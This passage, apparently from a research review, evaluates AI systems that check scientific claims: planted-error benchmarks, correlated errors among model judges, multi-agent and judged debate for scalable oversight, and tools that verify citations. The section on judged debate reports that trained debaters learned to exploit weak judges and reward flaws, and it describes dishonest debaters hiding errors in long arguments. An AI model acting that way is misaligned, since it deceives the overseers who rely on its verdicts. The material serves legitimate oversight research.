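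Nine models then judged the true and false answers one at a time. Gemma 3 27B did best, with 71% correct, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each scored 67%. The two models with 1 billion parameters were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even given that an answer contained a replaced term, GPT-4o located the term in only 47% of cases, so a checker can reject a false answer for the wrong reason.

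Showing a model the true and false versions side by side did not generally help. GPT-4o's score fell to 60% and Gemma 3 27B's to 56%, though Gemma 3 12B's rose from 65% to 71%. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) compared repeated answers using SelfCheckGPT, a sampling method described in the previous section, and obtained an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

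Errors in whole papers are harder to find, because the checker must first locate the suspicious passage. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 to insert one error that undermined a main claim into each of 713 versions of machine-learning papers. Five models could each flag up to ten passages per paper. GPT-5 flagged the error in 39.1% of cases, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 in 35.2%, Grok 4 in 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%.

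These scores are low partly by design. If a model could find an error it had inserted, Xi and colleagues discarded that error. This and the other filters removed 93% of GPT-5's candidate errors. A leading model had already missed the errors that remained, so other models with similar weaknesses would tend to miss them too.

Newer models have done better on other collections of errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, ranging from small slips to obvious contradictions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting essential information. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 real errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers.

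| Test | Errors | Best single model | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713 planted, machine learning | GPT-5 | 39% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 61% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81% |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| *Google's Paper Assistant Tool* | 29 real, mathematics and computer science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Over 50% |

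The rows differ in difficulty, so they do not show progress on a single scale. The last row allows a direct comparison, because the best model in the original test found 21.1% of the same real errors. However, the papers had been publicly retracted, and newer models may have seen the retractions in training.

Instructions can also make a large difference. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, it found 37%. GPT-5.5 found about 61% either way.

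These results cannot be used to calculate a residual error rate, because the tests do not report how often a checker rejects a true claim. Zubeldia and colleagues come closest, having run each system on papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on those papers were clearly false, but this does not show what share of true claims were flagged. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

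A test that ignores false alarms favours models that flag many issues. *K2-Horizon* (2026) evaluated 11 models on 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 known defects identified mainly from later corrections. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, and the others reported 2 to 7. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that this gave GPT-6 Astra an advantage, because extra reports were not penalised.

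### Attempts to make checkers less alike

Changing the wording, reordering the labels or raising the temperature had little effect on Kohli's panel, which still had 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the number to 1.94. Judges that read one another's reasoning might become even more alike, which is a concern for debate between models.

Kohli also tried to improve accuracy with the same votes by giving accurate judges more weight and by estimating each judge's typical errors. Of the methods that worked consistently, none closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

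Choosing models from different companies has brought only a small benefit. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the closest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap, 0.53 against 0.34, so a model from another family added more there than a new prompt did.

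Gorbett and colleagues tested whether lower correlation between two checkers reduces the number of false claims that both accept. They ran 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on five collections of claims and used probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

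Accuracy is usually the better criterion for choosing a second checker, provided someone has measured it on similar claims. In the worked example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the false claims that both checkers accept from 9.8 to 8.2. Raising each checker's catch rate from 80% to 90% would cut them to 4.2 with the correlation still at 0.36, and to 6.4 even if the correlation were 0.6.

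Pooling objections works better than voting when the aim is to find as many errors as possible. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, but all the systems together caught 93. A majority vote would have discarded any correct objection that only a few systems raised. Rerunning the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from differences between systems.

The gain was still far smaller than it would have been if the systems had erred independently. Given the individual scores of the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking, independent systems would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. The seven that every system missed were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Pooling also creates a lot of work, since the 11 systems made about 3,600 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. Litvak did not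 measure how many of the comments were wrong.

### Finding shared errors

Contradictions can expose shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. The share of false claims that both models accept is therefore at least the share of statement pairs on which this happens.

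The minimum can be far below the true error rate, because two models that both reject the true statement and accept the false one produce no contradiction. On three of the collections, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%. Half the statements in this test were false by design, so a smaller share of the claims the same models accept would be false in a mostly accurate literature.

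The team also trained a detector to recognise shared errors from the models' internal activity. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of claims it had trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar collections. An ordinary probe trained to separate true claims from false ones did better on familiar claims, at 0.90. The detector thus found no sign of shared errors that a good test of truth would miss.

Giving the checkers new information has had a much larger effect. When Zhou and Lin gave their three small judges a trusted reference for each claim, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claim, either in the altered statements or in a separate set of scientific claims. This is a best case, because the researchers had already found the right reference.

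Access to sources helps a checker only if it uses them. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, access to the preprint archive, where it could look up cited papers. It never retrieved one in the astrophysics test, and with detailed instructions it found 27% of the citation errors. The team's own system, Skepthical, has to read the cited papers, and it found 47%. On machine-learning papers, whose literature the models seemed to have learned better, Skepthical found 53% and Claude Code 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

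## Whether debate between models removes false claims

A checker can also get new information from another model's argument, and researchers call two such procedures "debate". In multi-agent debate, several model instances read one another's answers, revise their own, and settle on one by vote or summary. This reduces errors only if the participants correct themselves. In judged debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, often less capable than the debaters, chooses between them. The result depends on whether the judge can tell which side is right.

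### The rounds of a multi-agent debate

Du, Li and colleagues proposed the best-known form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set out its steps:

1. Each model instance, or agent, answers the question on its own and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' responses together with its own, and a prompt asks it to treat their reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
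3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The answer that most agents give in the last round becomes the final answer.

The procedure assumes that different agents make different errors. If two agents say that sotorasib targets KRAS G12C and a third says KRAS G12D, the third should change its answer after reading the others' reasoning. But if two agents start with G12D, the same process may lead the only correct agent to switch to the wrong answer. A majority vote would give the same result in both cases without discussion. Debate improves on a vote only if agents move towards right answers more often than away from them.

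Let s be the share of agents with the right answer, v the chance that a right agent abandons its answer in the next round, and r the chance that a wrong agent corrects its answer. After that round, the share with the right answer is

s(1 − v) + (1 − s)r

which is larger than s only if s is below r/(r + v). Suppose v is 10% and r is 20%. A group in which half the agents are right improves to 55%, but a group in which 80% are right declines to 76%. Debate can therefore harm a good group even when wrong agents change their minds twice as readily as right ones.

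Wynn and colleagues compared the vote before debate with the vote after two rounds. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three and gave each group three tests. Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on the common-sense test. The largest fall was from 40.0% to 28.0%, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on general-knowledge questions, and the largest gain was 5.6 percentage points. Many of the changes were no bigger than the margin of error, and all three models are now old.

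### False claims inside the reasoning

A vote concerns only the final answer, but a doctor or scientist also relies on the explanation. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, therefore counted false and unsupported claims in the explanations. They compared four systems, and in each system every agent ran on the same model:

- A single model answers alone.
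- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- In the debate, three agents exchange responses over two rounds, and a further agent writes the final answer.
- In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more answer again after reading the proposals, and one combines the results.

The team ran each system with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B, all with reasoning mode off. They tested each combination on 200 items from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's hospital notes, and finding unsupported statements in patient summaries.

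Another model, Gemma 4 31B, split each explanation into single claims. On the exam questions, it counted a claim as a contradiction if the official explanation or a medical text refuted it, and as a fabrication if neither confirmed or refuted it. On the two patient tasks, it counted claims that contradicted the patient's records and claims that contradicted each other. It agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

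Each of 36 comparisons set one of three multi-agent systems against a single model, across four models and three tasks. The multi-agent system had the better task score in 23 of them. The rate of hallucinated claims clearly fell in four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and clearly rose in eight, spread over the other three models. It did not clearly change in the other 24. About two of the 36 comparisons would show a clear change by chance alone, so a few of the 12 changes may not be real. The table shows the share of hallucinated claims on the exam questions for the models at the two extremes.

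| System | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 15.3% | 29.7% |
| Panel | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Debate | 14.3% | 35.1% |
| Hierarchy | 13.6% | 32.5% |

These percentages mostly count claims that the references could not settle, so they are not rates of proven falsehood. For GPT-5.4-mini alone, the references refuted 4.2% of claims and left 11.0% open. With the panel, DeepSeek's refuted claims fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, but its unsettled claims rose from 14.7% to 17.4%, even though the moderator was told to drop anything that only one specialist supported. One plausible reason is that an agent can object to a claim it has evidence against, but has no specific objection to a detail that nobody can check.

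Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made little difference to the hallucination rate, which changed by an average of +0.5 percentage points on the exam questions and −0.2 on the questions about hospital notes. Replacing one agent with a better model had a much larger effect. When Jang and colleagues kept the Llama agents' proposals but had GPT-5.4-mini write the final answer, the rate of refuted claims on the exam fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's rate on its own was 4.2%, so the six Llama agents gave no benefit on this measure.

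The team also tested self-correction, in which a model revises its own output. They showed each model the claims that the judge had flagged in its explanation and, for the exam questions, the reference that each claim had failed against. GPT-5.4-mini cut its refuted claims from 4.2% to 2.0%. DeepSeek also improved, Qwen improved on refuted claims only, and Llama showed no clear improvement. This order roughly matches how much each model gained or lost from working in a group, which suggests that the ability to use a correction matters in both settings, but four models are too few to establish this. The test was also easier than a debate, where nobody marks the errors in advance. In earlier work that Jang and colleagues cite, models repaired errors more reliably than they found them.

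### How groups lose right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured how often agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and from right to wrong. They ran ten agents, all copies of one model, for three rounds on arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and on difficult questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting (MMLU-Hard). In the debate version, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, while in the self-correction version it reread only its own previous answer. Both versions ended with a vote.

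| Test and model | One answer | Self-correction | Debate | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
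| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. If the rates in the last two columns stayed constant, the formula above implies that the share of agents with the right answer on GSM-Hard would move towards 73% for Qwen but only 13% for Ministral.

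Agents often adopted the most common answer from the previous round, in up to 85.5% of cases. This doesn't prove a fault by itself, since the most common answer may be right. It is better evidence of a fault when a group loses correct answers it already had. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent ended the debate with the right answer on 53.0% of the problems, but the group's vote was right on only 20.7%. The agents' correct answers were probably not lucky guesses, because a guess at a large number is rarely correct.

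Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction by the published token counts (the paper's summary gives the lower figure as 2.1), because every agent had to read the responses of nine others. In another control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard in that control, compared with 58.8% when it read relevant arguments.

Much of self-correction's large gain over a single answer may come from the extra attempts and the vote, since ten agents with three attempts each produced 30 answers. The result therefore does not show that one model can reliably find its own mistakes. It also does not show that debate fails for larger models or for agents with distinct roles, because Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only small models and assigned no such roles.

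### Better rules and more varied groups

Defenders of multi-agent debate reply that these experiments used identical agents and poor rules. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes, as a remedy, a collaborative debate between different models. Each debater must quote its evidence, and a program checks the quotation against the text. Debaters also concede correct points and list ways their own claims could be wrong. A judge then reads the exchange and decides.

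Chen and colleagues asked models to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses to three kinds of task. They used the F2 score, which combines the share of mistakes found with the share of flags that are correct and gives more weight to the first. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters, and GPT-4o-mini also as judge, the averages over ten runs were:

| Method | F2 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
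| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |
| Debate that seeks consensus | 82.1 |
| Debate in which each side tries to win | 62.1 |

Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, because collaborative debate also did better than sampling one model 14 times, which used about as many tokens. But the gain depended on the partner model. When the weaker Mistral Small replaced Llama, the score fell to 79.4, below that of GPT-4o-mini alone.

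The score also favours methods that flag a lot. On the mathematics task, the published figures for one run of the collaborative debate imply that it found nearly every mistake, but that about 35% of its flags were false alarms. A checker of scientific claims that performed this way would reject many true ones.

Wu, Li and Li (2025) also found support for variety in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which used logic puzzles in which some characters always lie. The models' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the group mattered most, while the order of discussion and the display of confidence scores mattered little. They also found that majority pressure suppresses independent correction.

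A majority vote between models discards some correct answers, and analyzing the debate could recover some of them. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran debates between three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the model in the minority was right in 25.5% of those splits. The team trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority, using features of the debate such as whether the minority kept its position and introduced new evidence. When the program overturned the majority, it replaced a wrong answer with a right one 81.2% of the time, not counting cases in which both answers were wrong. A language model given the same debates and the same task made the final answers less accurate overall.

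This may overstate the benefit in a new field, because He and colleagues tuned the program's threshold separately for each set of questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the majority and the minority would have been right on only 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.3% for the majority alone.

### The argument for judged debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models take turns defending opposing answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For example, if one model answers that 91 is prime, the other can reply that 7 × 13 = 91. The judge might not have found those factors, but can easily multiply them.

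Several premises connect that example to the general claim:

1. The debater on the true side knows a flaw in the false answer or can find one.
2. The debaters can narrow their dispute to a step small enough for the judge to check.
3. The judge decides by checking that step, and not by the debaters' confidence or style.
4. Training for victory therefore rewards true answers, since the side with the truth can win.

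The usual baseline for testing judged debate is consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a less capable judge decides whether to accept it. In many versions, the judge can ask questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that consultancy resembles ordinary use, in which one person questions one model. Many experiments make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would in the "open" version, where the model chooses which answer to defend.

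In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote a passage hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Newer experiments show more clearly which of the premises behind debate fail.

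### When no debater knows better

A debater cannot expose an error that it also makes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how much the critic's knowledge matters. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy, acting as critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model then judged the answer right or wrong. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict automatically.

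The table compares debate with open consultancy by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
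| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it had almost no advantage. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so greater solving skill alone did not ensure improvement.

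The judges also behaved differently. In the successful pairings, the judge checked the answer itself in at least 91% of the debates it judged correctly. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that included such a check fell from 82% in full consultancy to 31% in full debate. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues cannot say how much each condition matters, because they had only five pairings and the same two failed to meet both conditions.

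Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Suppose, for example, that 20% of answers are wrong and the judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones. About 7.7% of accepted answers are then wrong. If debate lowers the share of wrong answers the judge accepts to 21%, that figure falls to 5.5%.

When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing objections. An error shared by both models would look the same in a debate, because the critic would agree and the judge would get no warning. Assigning the debaters opposite sides would force one to object, but that debater would still need a good reason.

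### When the argument is too long to check

In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the later rounds of a debate, which are meant to narrow the dispute, had almost no effect. Where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of a debate while using fewer resources. The puzzles and programs may have been short enough for the judge to check without the dispute being narrowed further.

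Longer arguments raise a problem that researchers call obfuscation. A dishonest debater can present a long argument containing an error that the honest debater may be unable to find with a reasonable amount of work. The honest debater can then say that the argument must be wrong, but cannot point to a step for the judge to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. An honest estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, and does not have to locate the hidden error. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater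 can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

One condition is stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not overturn the conclusion. Many scientific arguments would probably meet this condition, such as those in which several independent experiments support the same result. A chain of 100 steps that must all be true is much less likely to meet it. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 37% chance. The proof also concerns ideal strategies and does not establish that trained models will find them.

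Zhang and colleagues study a related way to limit what a person has to check. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 20 requirements, and the organiser repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule violates one requirement, each check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the violation, and the chance of missing it after 60 accurate checks is 4.6%. But if the organiser has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a good schedule on each check, that schedule passes all 60 checks only 55% of the time. The method also requires knowing the chance that each check will expose a false claim, which is easy to calculate for a schedule but often impossible for a scientific interpretation.

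Breaking an argument into steps does not guarantee that people will judge the steps well. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions on each step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### When the judge believes the wrong side

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three turns each. The judges chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

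Debate raised non-experts' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The starting figure for debate was below 50% partly because the researchers had recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about each topic. The percentages correspond to about 92 judges, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Debate therefore clearly improved accuracy, though the final figure is not clearly better than chance.

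Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When groups voted after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The results for AI judges varied by model. These judges had no instructions about what to believe.

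| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title is too strong, because GPT-5.2 did improve. Most of these judges also started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had less room to improve. The most worrying result is for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that went from being right nearly three quarters of the time to doing no better than chance after reading a debate in which one side argued for the truth.

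Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whichever belief it was told to hold. These judges may simply have been following instructions, so their behaviour is weak evidence about beliefs that models learn in training.

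All of these debaters were told to argue but not trained to win. Training could make debaters better at finding flaws or at exploiting a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues report evidence of both from other work in 2026. In one experiment, training with a weaker judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained by a standard method in which an AI model supplies the reward.

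### Letting the debaters change sides

If weak judges struggle to settle a dispute, the debaters could try to settle it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two models that have given different answers. On each turn, the models identify the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

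The team used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. The table gives the average accuracy over two pairs of models, three sets of questions and two judges.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.6% |

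Disagreement resolution did much better than debate. Debate was no better at showing these judges which model was right than a coin toss, which would have scored 50%. Always trusting the better model would have beaten every method in the table. In each pair, the same model was better on all three sets of questions, so someone with a small answer key from the same field could have identified it.

The judge had little influence on the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. Jiang and colleagues describe agreement on a wrong answer as a trap. It also hides the initial disagreement, which could have prompted a person to look for evidence. A system that uses this method should keep the original answers and send cases where the models first disagreed for an outside check.

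The 62.1% does not apply to an ordinary set of questions, because the team left out every question that both models got wrong. Neither model could have corrected the other on those questions, and models often share their errors, as the previous section explained.

### Which false claims debate can expose

Debate works best when one participant has found a flaw that the others can confirm from material they already have, such as a program that fails on a particular input, an arithmetic mistake, or a statement that contradicts a patient's notes. Debate can also help with arbitrary errors, because another copy of the model may give the right answer. If most copies are right, though, a vote will remove the error with less computation. Debate is worth the extra computation mainly when the minority is right and can give a reason that the majority or a judge can test.

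Some overstated interpretations may also belong in this group. For example, a critic could have challenged Kosmos's conclusion about cooled mice using only the description of the data. The experiments above mostly used questions with fixed answers, so they do not show how often critics would notice such overstatements in real research.

Debate usually fails to remove a misconception that all the models learned in training, because none of them objects to it. Even if the rules require one debater to object, that debater has to find an argument it would not otherwise have made, and the judge may share the misconception.

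Confabulated details are even harder to remove when no participant has the missing information. Suppose one model says that an obscure trial enrolled 212 patients and another says 187, but the true number is 240. If a vote or a judge must pick a winner, the accepted claim will be false whichever model argues better. Allowing the verdict "neither is supported" would prevent that, and either model could fairly object that the other has given no source. But the models can't find the right number by arguing, so someone has to look it up in the trial's records.

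## Checking claims against sources, proofs and experiments

An external check is one whose result depends on something other than a model's judgment. For example, a trial's records can settle how many patients it enrolled, because their contents do not depend on what any model has learned. Proof checkers and experiments can also provide external checks. A measurement can contradict a misconception that every model in a panel has learned.

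External checks usually answer a narrower question than the one people care about, because someone first has to turn the claim into something checkable, such as a title to look up, a formal statement to prove or a sample to measure. If this step changes the claim or covers only part of it, a false claim can pass even though the check worked.

### Whether the cited work exists

A claim with a citation can go wrong in three ways. The cited work may not exist, may exist but not support the claim, or may support the claim but be wrong itself. Software is best at checking whether the work exists, though even that takes several steps.

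Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, describe a lookup program called CiteVerifier. One reference they examined, from a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with an article titled "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection". CiteVerifier handles a reference like this as follows:

1. A parser splits the reference into title, authors, journal and year.
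2. The program looks for the title among references it has already checked.
3. If the title is not there, it searches DBLP, an index of computer science papers, and Google Scholar.
4. If those fail, it searches the web, which may turn up technical reports and papers too new for the indexes.
5. If there is still no match, a language model parses the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the search repeats.
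6. The program compares the cited title with the closest title found, character by character. It accepts the reference if the similarity is above 0.9, which allows a difference of a word or two in a long title.

The team found no trace of the Brown and Wilson article and concluded that it was probably a language model's invention.

The program compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with the wrong authors or year. It can also flag a real work that was cited carelessly. One paper shortened a title so much that neither index found it, and the team had to find the original by hand. An index entry also doesn't prove that a work exists. Google Scholar lists one article on detecting tampered computer chips only because other papers cite it, and the article isn't in the journal's archive.

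To measure how often models invent references, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could extract, CiteVerifier found no match for 50.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 14% to 95%. Hand checks found no mistakes among 400 accepted references and eight among 400 rejected ones.

The models date from December 2024 to September 2025, so current models may do much better. Asking for long lists also differs from ordinary use, and Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline. Surprisingly, turning on online search did not consistently reduce the rate.

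Many of these errors look like confabulation. The share of false references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, a year for which most of the models had little or no training data. False references also recurred less often than real ones when the team repeated a request. Repeating a request would therefore expose some of them, but looking up each reference is more conclusive.

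The team also asked each model to judge 100 references, half real and half invalid, with search turned on. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | False references when writing | Real references accepted | Invalid references rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14% | 32% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 24% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 16% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 40% | 24% |
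| ERNIE 4.5 | 72% | 12% | 100% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 95% | 38% | 58% |
| Average of all 13 | 53% | 31% | 45% |

Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. ERNIE did best, at 56%, but only because it rejected nearly everything. The invalid references came from published papers and had already got past reviewers, so they may have been unusually convincing.

A checker this poor leaves a higher share of invalid references among those it accepts than there was in the original list. Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are invalid. The average model would accept 55 of those and 281 of the 900 real ones, so about 16% of the accepted references would be invalid, up from 10% before the check. Access to search did not ensure a proper lookup, as with Claude Code in the astrophysics test described earlier. A program that always runs the search is safer than a model that may skip it.

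Even a good lookup program produces many false alarms when most references are real. In the test on model-written lists, where half the references were false, about 98% of CiteVerifier's rejections were right. When Xu and colleagues ran it on published conference papers, it flagged 2,530 references, of which only 29% were invalid. Another 51% were real works, and 19% were websites, software and other non-academic sources. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort them. (A later section covers how many invented references have reached the published literature.)

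### Whether the source supports the sentence

Retrieval systems avoid most invented references by citing only documents they have found. *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers. The system writes an answer from the passages it retrieves, reviews its draft, and searches again if something is missing. In the paper's tests, GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts.

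Citation accuracy here has two parts: the share of citations that support their sentences, and the share of statements needing support that have it. A system could do well on the first by citing sources only for its safest sentences, so both are necessary, though neither measures whether the cited paper is right.

A program that checks whether cited sources support a text first splits the text into single claims and fetches the source cited for each. It then looks for the relevant passage and asks a language model whether the passage supports the claim. For example, a sentence might state that STARD10 moves phospholipids between membranes and cite a paper that reports only which phospholipids the protein binds. The sentence is true and the paper is real, but the citation does not support the sentence, because a protein can bind phospholipids without moving them between membranes.

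The last step relies on a model's opinion, so this check is only partly external. But the model's task is much easier than recalling the fact, because it is given the evidence. The three small judges that Zhou and Lin tested stopped unanimously accepting false claims once they had a trusted reference for each claim.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a tool that checks whether statements in medical answers are supported by the sources they cite. Its judgments matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. It found that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were not supported by the cited sources. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows that finding real documents does not ensure that they support a model's statements.

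Support checkers are useful for listing suspicious citations, but a paper that passes may still contain several bad ones. Even the best systems tested by Zubeldia and colleagues missed many of the planted citation errors.

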